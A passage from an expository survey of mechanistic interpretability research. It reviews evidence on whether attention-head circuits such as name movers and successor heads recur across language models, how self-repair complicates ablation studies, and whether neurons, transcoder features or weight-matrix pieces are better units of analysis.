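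Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. Induction heads also emerged early, as Olsson and colleagues had found. But the heads doing these jobs changed later, while performance on the tasks stayed stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, head 5.9 stopped producing the next item in ordered series, just as head 11.0 got better at it.

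To find out whether the procedure stayed the same, the team split the name circuit into three steps. Duplicate-token and induction heads act on the inhibition heads, these act on the name movers, and the name movers and copy suppression heads act on the logits. For each step, they computed

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of heads with the expected role}}{\text{effect of all heads that could act at this step}}$$

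If all heads together have a direct effect of 3 logits and the name movers and copy suppression heads account for 2.4 of those logits, the share for the last step is 80%. Across training and in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The shares did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the same kinds of head remained responsible for most of the behavior, but the models did differ. Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, while the larger models did. Copy suppression heads helped in Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the right name's score. Larger models also spread each role over more heads. The team tested the stability of the procedure only on the name task. All the Pythia models learned from the same data, which could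 explain much of the agreement.

Larger models are harder to check. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, answered multiple-choice questions. The usual methods still worked, and the researchers used them to find a small set of heads and MLP blocks that directly affected the answer. Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right option and promote it, much as a name mover promotes a name.

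The team tried to explain how these heads find the right label. They could compress the heads' queries and keys into far fewer dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions, and the compressed versions partly encoded an option's place in the list, such as "second item". But this explained only part of the heads' behaviour after even a small change in the labels, from the usual A, B, C and D to random letters. Copying heads do exist at this scale, but this description of how they work is incomplete.

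### Heads that produce the next item

Successor heads are among the best evidence that the same component recurs across model families. When such a head attends to "Tuesday", it raises the logit of "Wednesday", and it does the same for months and numbers. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The heads relied on similar features in different models, including some that track a number's last digit.

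The test for successor heads resembles the one for copying. Tigges and colleagues run each token's embedding through the first MLP block, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. In a successor head, "3" should raise the logit of "4" more than that of any other item on a list of numbers, days and months. The head's score is the share of items that pass this test. Unlike Bali and colleagues' score, this score measures what a head writes.

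Xu instead picked candidate successor heads by how strongly they attend to the latest item in a series. In OLMo 1B and the related OLMoE, the top candidate gave that item at least 95% of its attention. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave it only 7% and gave 91% to the token before it. Removing OLMo's top five candidates lowered accuracy on ordered series by 81 points, but all five were in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered it by 58 points on average. Attention is therefore a poor way to identify successor heads, and these results do not contradict the earlier ones.

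### The same task in English and Chinese

Models trained on different languages have almost no training text in common, so any parts they share are unlikely to come from memorising the same sentences. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) translated the name task into Chinese and compared GPT-2 small with the Chinese model CPM, which has the same architecture. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.5% of the time, and CPM 84.5%.

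Using path patching, the team found a similar circuit in both models, despite their very different training data. CPM has duplicate-token heads, induction heads, an inhibition head and three name movers, mostly in different positions from GPT-2's. It lacks GPT-2's negative name movers, but has a copy suppression head that lowers the repeated name's logit, as in Pythia. However, the team classified the heads with tests designed for GPT-2's circuit, which work better for identifying familiar roles than new ones.

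They also compared the two languages within BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. This tests whether one model reuses the same heads across languages, rather than whether separately trained models develop the same heads. How often each head was important in English correlated at 0.72 with how often it was important in Chinese, compared with 0.48 for an unrelated English task. The main heads also had the same functions in both languages.

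Another task involved the past tense, which changes the verb in English but not in Chinese. In Qwen2-0.5B, the same copying heads supplied the verb in both languages, but two other heads favoured past-tense forms and mattered mainly in English. Removing the last few MLP blocks cut the rate at which the model preferred the correct English form from 97% to 47%, but barely affected the Chinese task. The model therefore seems to use a shared mechanism for both languages, with extra parts where the grammar requires them.

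### Three models, three main contributors

Xu's study gives the strongest evidence against a single circuit for the name task. It covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through 8 of the 64 small MLPs in each layer. All three gave the recipient a higher logit than the repeated name on at least 99.6% of prompts. Xu then removed groups of heads selected by their attention patterns. The table shows how much each removal changed the share of prompts where the recipient was the model's top prediction, in percentage points.

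| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend in the induction pattern | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the recipient | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important group of heads was different in each model. In Pythia, it was the previous-token heads. In OLMo, it was the heads that attend to the repeated name, as inhibition heads do. In OLMoE, it was the heads that attend to the recipient, as name movers do. Random heads from the same layers had much smaller effects in OLMo and OLMoE.

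The three models are more alike than they appear in the table. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name did not change the top prediction, but it cut the recipient's lead over that name from 3.95 logits to 0.95, so these heads matter in all three models. Both these heads and those that attend to the recipient contribute in Pythia too. Removing the second group alone seemed to help, but removing both groups made the model rank the wrong name above the recipient's.

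Previous-token heads are also part of GPT-2's circuit, where they pass information to the induction heads. They could therefore matter in Pythia because they perform an earlier step of the same procedure. But removing Pythia's induction heads reduced performance by only one point, so the information probably bypasses them.

Xu found that OLMoE depended most on previous-token heads in the three other tasks, which involved years, ordered series and matching people to cities. Xu suggests that models with many small MLPs may generally build on these heads. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and the difference on the year task was about one point. OLMo, which has ordinary MLP blocks, also depended most on previous-token heads when matching people to cities.

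There are two more reasons to be cautious about Xu's results. On Xu's prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the recipient only 57% of the time, compared with 99.5% in Zhang and colleagues' test, so the prompts or the scoring must differ in some important way. Xu also had only one training run of each model, so some of the differences between families could be due to random seeds.

### Does the similarity come from the task?

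*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* offers evidence that the name task has more than one practical solution, so a lack of alternatives may not explain why two models share a circuit for it. In the paper, a one-layer model with two attention heads and no MLP blocks or normalisation solved a symbolic version of the task perfectly. One head plays an additive role and the other a contrastive one.

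For example, two heads could be enough if the names always appeared in the same three places, as in "Mary, John, John". One head attends equally to the first two places and raises the logit of each name there by 1. The other attends to the third place and lowers the logit of the name there by 1. "Mary" ends with a logit of 1, while "John" and every absent name end with 0. No head has to detect the repetition or redirect a copying head. These numbers are invented, and the trained model may work differently.

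A two-layer model with one head per layer performed about as well using a different mechanism. Its second head used the first head's output to determine where to attend, which is closer to what happens in GPT-2. So at least two arrangements can perform the task, and both are much smaller than GPT-2's circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

Ordinary language models do far more than this task, and some of their parts probably exist for other reasons. Induction heads help with any repeated text, and copy suppression corrects overconfident copying in general. When GPT-2, Pythia and CPM all use such heads to choose a name, they may be reusing parts that general training on text had already produced. This would explain why they share steps that the task does not require, and why copy suppression recurs but helps in some models and hurts in another.

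GPT-2 and CPM have the same architecture, which could still account for some of the agreement. The models that Bhardia and colleagues tested on comparing numbers varied more in design, and they also seemed to differ more in how they made the comparison. Separating the effects of architecture, training text and random seed would require training several seeds of each architecture on each set of texts. Bali and colleagues varied the seeds and architectures, but they measured attention patterns rather than circuits.

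## Does a part keep its job when the prompt changes or other parts are removed?

Researchers usually name a part based on how it behaves on one kind of prompt in an intact model. GPT-2 small's name movers got their label from their behavior on sentences with two names, one of which occurs twice. If name mover 9.9 attended to "Mary" in another sentence and lowered that name's logit, the label would be wrong. If it still copied names but used a different cue to find them, or if other heads did the copying instead, the label would only need to be narrowed. Tests with new prompts and with parts removed have found both wrong labels and labels that were too broad, though the latter are more common.

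### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues proposed that the name circuit discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. If a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes between the clause that introduces Mary and John and the clause about John's gift, both names occur twice and this algorithm gives no answer. The team used such prompts to try to make GPT-2 small fail.

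| Sentences | Average lead of the recipient, in logits | Giver ranked above recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| With an extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| With an extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The second row shows that an extra sentence alone does not hurt performance. Repeating the recipient's name does, as expected if the model relies on repetition. But GPT-2 was still right on more than three-quarters of these prompts, while a model that relied only on repetition would be right on about half. Wang and colleagues noticed that the inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but did not analyse the sentences further. Their description of the task suggests a rule that would still work, which is to choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause.

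In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences that mention the recipient two or three times. When they inserted "Mary was happy" into the middle of the usual sentence about Mary and John, the model chose "Mary" with about 89% confidence. The published circuit also did well when they ran it alone, partly because of how the test works. The circuit consists of heads at particular positions, and its duplicate-token and induction heads operate only at the second "John". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, including whatever the model computes at the second "Mary", so the isolated circuit never receives the information that "Mary" is repeated too. The team calls this S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the giver.

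The full model has no such protection, so Nainani and colleagues also searched for circuits on the new sentences. The circuits they found contained all 26 original heads, plus 10 or 20 extra connections depending on the variant. They conclude that the circuit is more general than the algorithm meant to describe it. Their result shows that the algorithm doesn't fully describe the circuit, but it supports the labels of the individual heads, since the new circuits still use the same heads.

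The algorithm also merges detecting a repeated name with suppressing it, though a model can do the first without the second. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) followed 15 training runs in which accuracy on the name task fell below chance before recovering. During this dip, a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy from Pythia-160M's activations at the second "John" whether the name was a repeat, but the model chose the right name only 41% of the time. The same kind of classifier scored about 89% on an untrained model, so an intervention gives better evidence. Replacing the activations at the second "John" with those for an unrepeated name increased the correct name's lead over "John" by 0.94 logits during the dip, but reduced it by 4.13 after the recovery. The repetition therefore made the model favour "John" during the dip and avoid it afterwards. A head can thus keep detecting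 repeats while the effect of its signal reverses.

### A circuit for every prompt

Averaging a circuit over many prompts can hide differences in how the model handles them, even when all the prompts are standard sentences. The forum post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* describes running GPT-2 small on about 9 million sentences, covering every combination of names, places and objects in the templates that mention the giver first. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them, and sentences with the name "Lisa" were a notable source of errors.

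Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore traced a separate circuit for each prompt, including the sentence about Jack and Kelly. They wrote 3,000 sentences, with 100 examples for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and used every sentence that the model completed correctly. Their method needs only one run of the model per sentence:

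1. Find the components that directly raise the right name's logit.
2. For each head among them, split its QK matrix into simple pieces with the singular value decomposition. Each earlier component's output along one of these pieces is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the head's attention to its chosen token. The estimate takes account of softmax, so a signal also counts if it weakens a competing token.
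4. Remove the strongest signals one at a time until the attention drops below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit.
5. Repeat the process for any attention heads that sent those signals.

The team then measured how many connections and signals each pair of circuits shared, and grouped similar circuits. They found no single circuit for the task in any of their three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families, depending on whether the giver or the recipient came first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits differed mainly by wording, so sentences about "working at" a place had different circuits from sentences about "commuting to" one. In Gemma-2 2B, neither the order of giver and recipient nor the wording separated the circuits cleanly.

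Franco and colleagues propose that researchers should study families of prompts instead of whole tasks. As a summary of each family, they use the circuit that is most similar on average to the others in it. Comparing these summaries in GPT-2 small showed three patterns:

- Head 5.9 received and matched nearly the same signals in both name orders.
- Head 3.2 in one family received much the same signals as head 4.7 in the other, so different heads seemed to do similar work.
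- Name mover 9.9 was in both families, but the signals that directed its attention were so different that their cosine similarity was negative.

Head 9.9 still copies a name in either order, but no single description of how it finds the name fits both orders. The last pattern is therefore consistent with a narrower label that describes only the copying.

### When different circuits do the same thing

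Two circuits can have different parts and still compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not check whether one family's circuit also works on another family's prompts. Makou's group ran that kind of check on a simpler task, using the 75 circuits described earlier. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to supply the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four.

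The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, two searches on words from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for searches on different bands. This difference is statistically reliable, but small compared with how much repeated searches on the same band disagreed. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in the four bigger models.

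To find out whether the differences mattered, the team started from the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They added the connections found for only one condition, then measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition itself}}$$

A connection that served only rare words would give a ratio near 0. In Pythia-1.4b, the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points, a ratio of 0.97. The lowest ratio in any model was 0.81. Connections that looked specific to one band therefore helped with all of them. They were also unstable, since only 1–2% appeared in all three searches on their own band. The shared connections included most of the familiar copying mechanism. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were among the parts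 used in every condition.

A test that always reported "no difference" would give the same result, so the team also trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant copying a word from the prompt, and another meant recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that the model used different components for each rule, and the circuit comparison also found this difference.

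The comparison also depended on which connections the team counted as part of a circuit. Accuracy in Pythia-1.4b was 85 points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the parts in the shared core than when they kept only the connections their search had selected. A circuit described as a list of heads can therefore pass a test largely because of connections that nobody has examined, which is one reason for caution about Nainani and colleagues' finding that all 26 heads carry over.

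Makou and colleagues' result does not overturn the two families in GPT-2 small, because swapping the order of two names changes the structure of a sentence, while swapping rare words for common ones does not. The difference in head 9.9 is also between signals inside a component, which their method cannot distinguish. Their warning applies better to Pythia-160M, whose "working" and "commuting" circuits look more like one mechanism drawn as two diagrams. When Franco and colleagues compared these circuits, most of the closely matching signals went to the same heads, with different words in the same places.

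### Removing the name movers

Another way to test a label is to remove parts and see what the rest of the model does. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they removed all three name movers at once, but the recipient's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads contributed much more after the removal, and the team called eight of them "backup name movers".

The eight backup name movers do not all behave alike in the intact model. Four act much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and head 11.2 prefers the giver. Head 9.7 attends to the second mention of the giver and writes against that name. The team chose these heads by the size of their effect after the name movers were removed, so we can infer little about what a head normally does from its membership in the group.

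The negative name movers now lowered the recipient's lead less, and head 10.7 even began to raise it. "Lowers the right name" is therefore the wrong description of head 10.7. The change fits the later account by McDougall and colleagues, in which the head suppresses whichever earlier word the model already predicts. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head would suppress it less. The head could raise the recipient's lead if it now suppressed "John" more than "Mary", though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

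Backup heads complicate the claim that the circuit is complete. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads with one role, affected the circuit and the full model about equally. Only the greedy search mentioned earlier, which adds heads to a set one at a time, found sets whose removal affected the two differently, with a gap of up to 87% of the model's normal lead. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Such mixtures are hard to interpret, so it is unclear what the circuit is missing.

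Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later reached a similar conclusion with a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces every value that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its value from another prompt. Preserving only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads kept 22% of the lead, though the result varied enormously between prompts. Variengien's best guess is that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and have no short description.

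### Why later parts compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2's backup behaviour came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed one whole attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's favoured answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Dropout may still encourage backup behaviour in GPT-2, but such behaviour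 can arise without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation in ordinary text and removed single heads. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution to the right token's logit and Δlogit is the change in the logit itself. If removing a head takes away a contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcorrected, and the right token's logit rose.

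Part of this compensation comes from the final normalisation of the residual stream. A head that helps to predict the right token often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the residual vector, and the normalisation then scales up what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5. If removing the head increases the scaling by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The size of the effect also depends on what value replaces the head's output, and zero ablation can distort the scaling most.

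Another part of the repair comes from neurons that counteract earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. On a given token, a few neurons in the last MLP block often account for much of the repair, but they change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Calling these backup neurons would be misleading, because they contribute to the repair by doing less of what they usually do.

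Neither mechanism explains why new heads begin to copy names. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads respond to the same signal that a name needs copying. In their account, the earliest head copies the name and may also signal that the copying is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the original signal stays in the residual stream and a later head responds to it. In support of this idea, the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text in an intact model. They also begin to copy names on the name task if they receive the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. This suggests that they act as backups in this task but that their general function is closer to name moving.

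The idea does not extend to every head. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that later parts do not compensate when previous-token and induction heads are removed, perhaps because every prompt needs these heads or because other parts cannot easily do the same work. They also regard inhibition heads as evidence that not every part of a model works by improving the same running guess.

Self-repair makes small ablation effects hard to interpret. When Xu removed five heads from OLMo and accuracy on the year task fell by 0.6 points, the heads might have been unimportant, or later parts might have replaced them. Incomplete repair interferes less with finding a circuit's main parts, since a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial compensation, but it can easily change whether a borderline component appears to matter.

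### Heads with several jobs

An intact head can also have more than one use on familiar prompts. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small behave as induction heads on random text. In the year task they fetch the start year's digits, which is nearly the same job, but in the name task their output points to the first "John".

These heads still find a match in the same way, so the name task is consistent with their label. But it shows that an induction head can matter for reasons other than copying the next token. The effect of its output depends on which later heads read it and which part they use. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode the position, so the second job has a clear effect but is not fully explained.

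Franco and colleagues cite *Beyond Components* (2025), in which Ahmad, Joshi and Modi split heads into singular directions and found that one head can carry out several independent computations at once. A single phrase describing such a head may be accurate for only some of its directions. Ablating the whole head cannot separate these computations because it removes them all together.

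## Are heads and neurons the right units at all?

A head that carries out several computations at once is a poor candidate for a primitive. Neurons have the same problem, since a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), superposition arises because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. The model therefore spreads each concept over many neurons.

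Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three concepts as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only concept A is active, measuring the activity along each arrow gives 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two. If the model sets negative values to zero, it recovers A exactly. When A and B are both active, the measurements for A and B are only 0.5, and when all three concepts are active, the arrows cancel out. The arrangement therefore works best if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because each neuron responds to at least two of the concepts.

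If superposition is common, the recurring parts of a model may not be heads or neurons. Researchers have tried using learned features, patterns of connections, groups of neurons and pieces of weight matrices as units instead.

### Learned features

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of network that Goodfire applied to GPT-2's year task. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The estimated output of the block in layer $\ell$ is

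$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ lists the activations of the features in layer *k*, and the matrix sets what they write to layer $\ell$. Training rewards accurate estimates and penalises active features.

In an 18-layer model, the team replaced every MLP block with these estimates, using up to 10 million features. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong, as well as easy ones where it was more than 80% confident.

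To study a single prompt more exactly, the team adds the transcoder's errors back in and fixes the attention weights and normalisation at their original values. The rewritten model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If feature *s* has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to feature *t*, it adds 1.5 to the input of *t*. An attribution graph shows all these effects. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

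Anthropic's companion study applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. When the model completed "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The step through Texas is informative because a model could also get the answer from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

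However, an attribution graph describes only one prompt, while a primitive has to perform the same function on other prompts too. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between features, which apply to every prompt. These weights were often harder to interpret because of interference between unrelated features, but they helped explain how the model adds small numbers.

The graphs also fail to show why attention heads attend where they do (QK). They trace only what the heads write (OV), because the method holds attention fixed. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to their first letters, but almost no influence from "National". The team suspects that "National" mainly affects where heads attend. On GPT-2's name task, such a graph could show a name mover copying "Mary",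 but would miss the inhibition heads' effect on the name mover's attention.

A more basic concern is that the transcoder may produce the same outputs in a different way from the network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a hand-built network. The network takes four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced all the outputs without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer that wrote the final answer directly. Its graph implies that the second layer does not use the first layer's results, but removing the second layer's neuron breaks the network.

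The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length 2, whereas four separate features that each write one of those vectors would have a total length of 4. One early feature that writes to many layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than several features that follow the computation step by step.

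There are signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes toy problems in which single-layer transcoders can also use a different mechanism from the one they imitate.

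### Patterns of wiring

Features might connect in recurring ways even if the individual features differ between prompts. An informal 2026 analysis looked for such patterns in 99 attribution graphs, using a method from the study of gene networks. It counted how often each way of connecting three nodes occurred and compared the counts with those in randomly rewired graphs. In the rewired graphs, each node kept its number of connections, and connections still ran from earlier to later layers.

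All 99 graphs had unusually many feedforward loops, in which node A affects node C both directly and through node B, and 97% had unusually many simple chains from A to B to C. The overall profile was much the same for arithmetic, code, factual recall and other tasks, though the strength of individual patterns varied.

A feedforward loop is not a primitive in the sense used for copying heads, because we can't infer what it computes from its shape. In the Dallas graph, one loop connects the word "state" to early features that represent it. Another, near the output, passes the idea of a capital forward, but its direct connection suppresses that idea. So the same pattern can strengthen a signal or partly cancel it.

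The design of transformers also makes these loops likely. A component's output stays in the residual stream, so if A affects C through B, it can usually affect C directly too. Features with related meanings may also tend to connect to one another, and random rewiring would destroy that tendency. The most prominent pattern also depends on the tracing method. On 21 prompts given to a Claude Haiku model, it was the feedforward loop with single-layer transcoders, but chains were slightly more prominent with cross-layer ones. The analysis is better evidence about the structure of attribution graphs than about shared functions.

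### A second look at neurons

Learned features seemed necessary partly because circuits of neurons looked too large to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring what an MLP block writes to the residual stream instead of its neurons' activations. The block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages useful distinctions to align with individual neurons during training. No similar pressure applies to the individual numbers in the block's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, using activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

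The main test was subject–verb agreement, in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The team ranked neurons using pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, then tested the circuits on new pairs. They kept the highest-ranked neurons and set the rest to average values. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, the circuit preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right form, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it.

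These neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, but only when the team ranked the neurons with relevance patching. Their wiring was still complex, since recovering more than 80% of the preference took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons.

Arora and colleagues also looked for the Dallas mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched Anthropic's groups of features in Claude. The match is less surprising because they chose the neurons by hand, so their interventions are better evidence. Rescaling the activations of five of the groups changed the answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name another state's capital.

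One neuron that promotes capitals had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and rescaling it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The two studies suggest that similar intermediate steps appear in models from different developers, though one describes them with features and the other with neurons.

The parts of a small circuit may still be hard to describe. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) discusses tests in which a language model uses a description of a unit to predict its activity. Autoencoder features score much better than neurons on these tests, even when compared with only the most active neurons in a layer.

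Other researchers think neurons are easier to understand than these scores suggest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October 2026 that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata thinks it detects pointed things, because it also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

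Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. A preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B is about 90%, counting positive and negative activity separately. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that such descriptions can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a clear meaning could do something else in combination with other neurons.

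### Groups of neurons that recur

Small neuron circuits are not necessarily reusable. Li and Subramani found that most of the neurons that mattered for one example of a task did not matter for most other examples. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, therefore searched for groups that recur across ordinary text, without choosing the tasks first. They used Llama-3.1-8B and worked in four steps:

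1. For each of ten million prompts, estimate every neuron's influence on the model's top prediction, and keep the five most influential neurons in each layer. The estimate is $|n_u\, \partial \log p / \partial n_u|$, the neuron's activation times the sensitivity of the prediction to that activation.
2. Connect two neurons if they appear together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
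3. Divide the resulting network into groups at six levels of detail, and keep those with no more than 128 neurons.
4. Test the groups on another ten million prompts.

A group passes both tests on a prompt if removing it from a chosen set of layers changes the prediction substantially, and removing almost everything else from those layers changes it little. The team also checks that the MLP neurons in those layers matter at all, since otherwise any group would pass the second test. A few neurons that are important on more than 20% of prompts are never removed.

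One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without these neurons it predicts "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without regard to whether the group had passed on them. The table shows how much the predictions changed, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

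| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median shift |
|---|---|
| The six in the group | 4.99 |
| All 86,016 except four that stay on | 3.15 |
| All except the group and those four | 0.053 |

Removing the group did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in its layers, perhaps because some of the other neurons favour words that start with a consonant and the group normally outweighs them.

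The six neurons overlap in function rather than carrying out six separate steps. In tests on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers removed, the strongest of the six reduced the average shift from 4.56 to 0.68 by itself. Yet removing any one neuron from the full group, including the strongest, left the shift between 0.06 and 0.07. The team calls this redundant voting. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the shift from 0.05 to 7.37.

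Some groups help with a wider range of prompts. One contributes to multiplying, factorising numbers and converting kilometres to miles. Shilov and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that help with addition. The model reuses this mechanism for questions about hours, weekdays and months. The addition mechanism is closer to a building block than the group for "an" is, because the same calculation is useful in several contexts.

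The groups explain only part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed the tests in at least one layer, and on 3.3%, a single group passed across at least 12 layers. Because the team tried many combinations of groups and layers, some would pass by chance. In a smaller experiment, the real groups covered 9.9% of prompts and groups with shuffled members covered 2.9%, so the real groups did clearly better than chance. Even a prompt that counts as explained may still depend heavily on neurons in other layers.

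Most of the groups also have narrow functions. A language model classified 42.3% of them as promoting common words and phrases, such as "each other", and only 3.7% as retrieving information or computing something. Some of these labels may be wrong. The search could also miss broader mechanisms, because it examined only the last token position and assigned each neuron to one group at each level of detail.

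### Pieces of weight matrices

Heads and neurons are divisions that a model's designers chose, and training could produce mechanisms that cross them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for the divisions in the trained weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads from one direction and writes to another, as in the singular value decomposition that Merullo and colleagues used for inhibition heads. But the new method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms in superposition. It chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's output, and a second network learns to predict which pieces are needed for each token.

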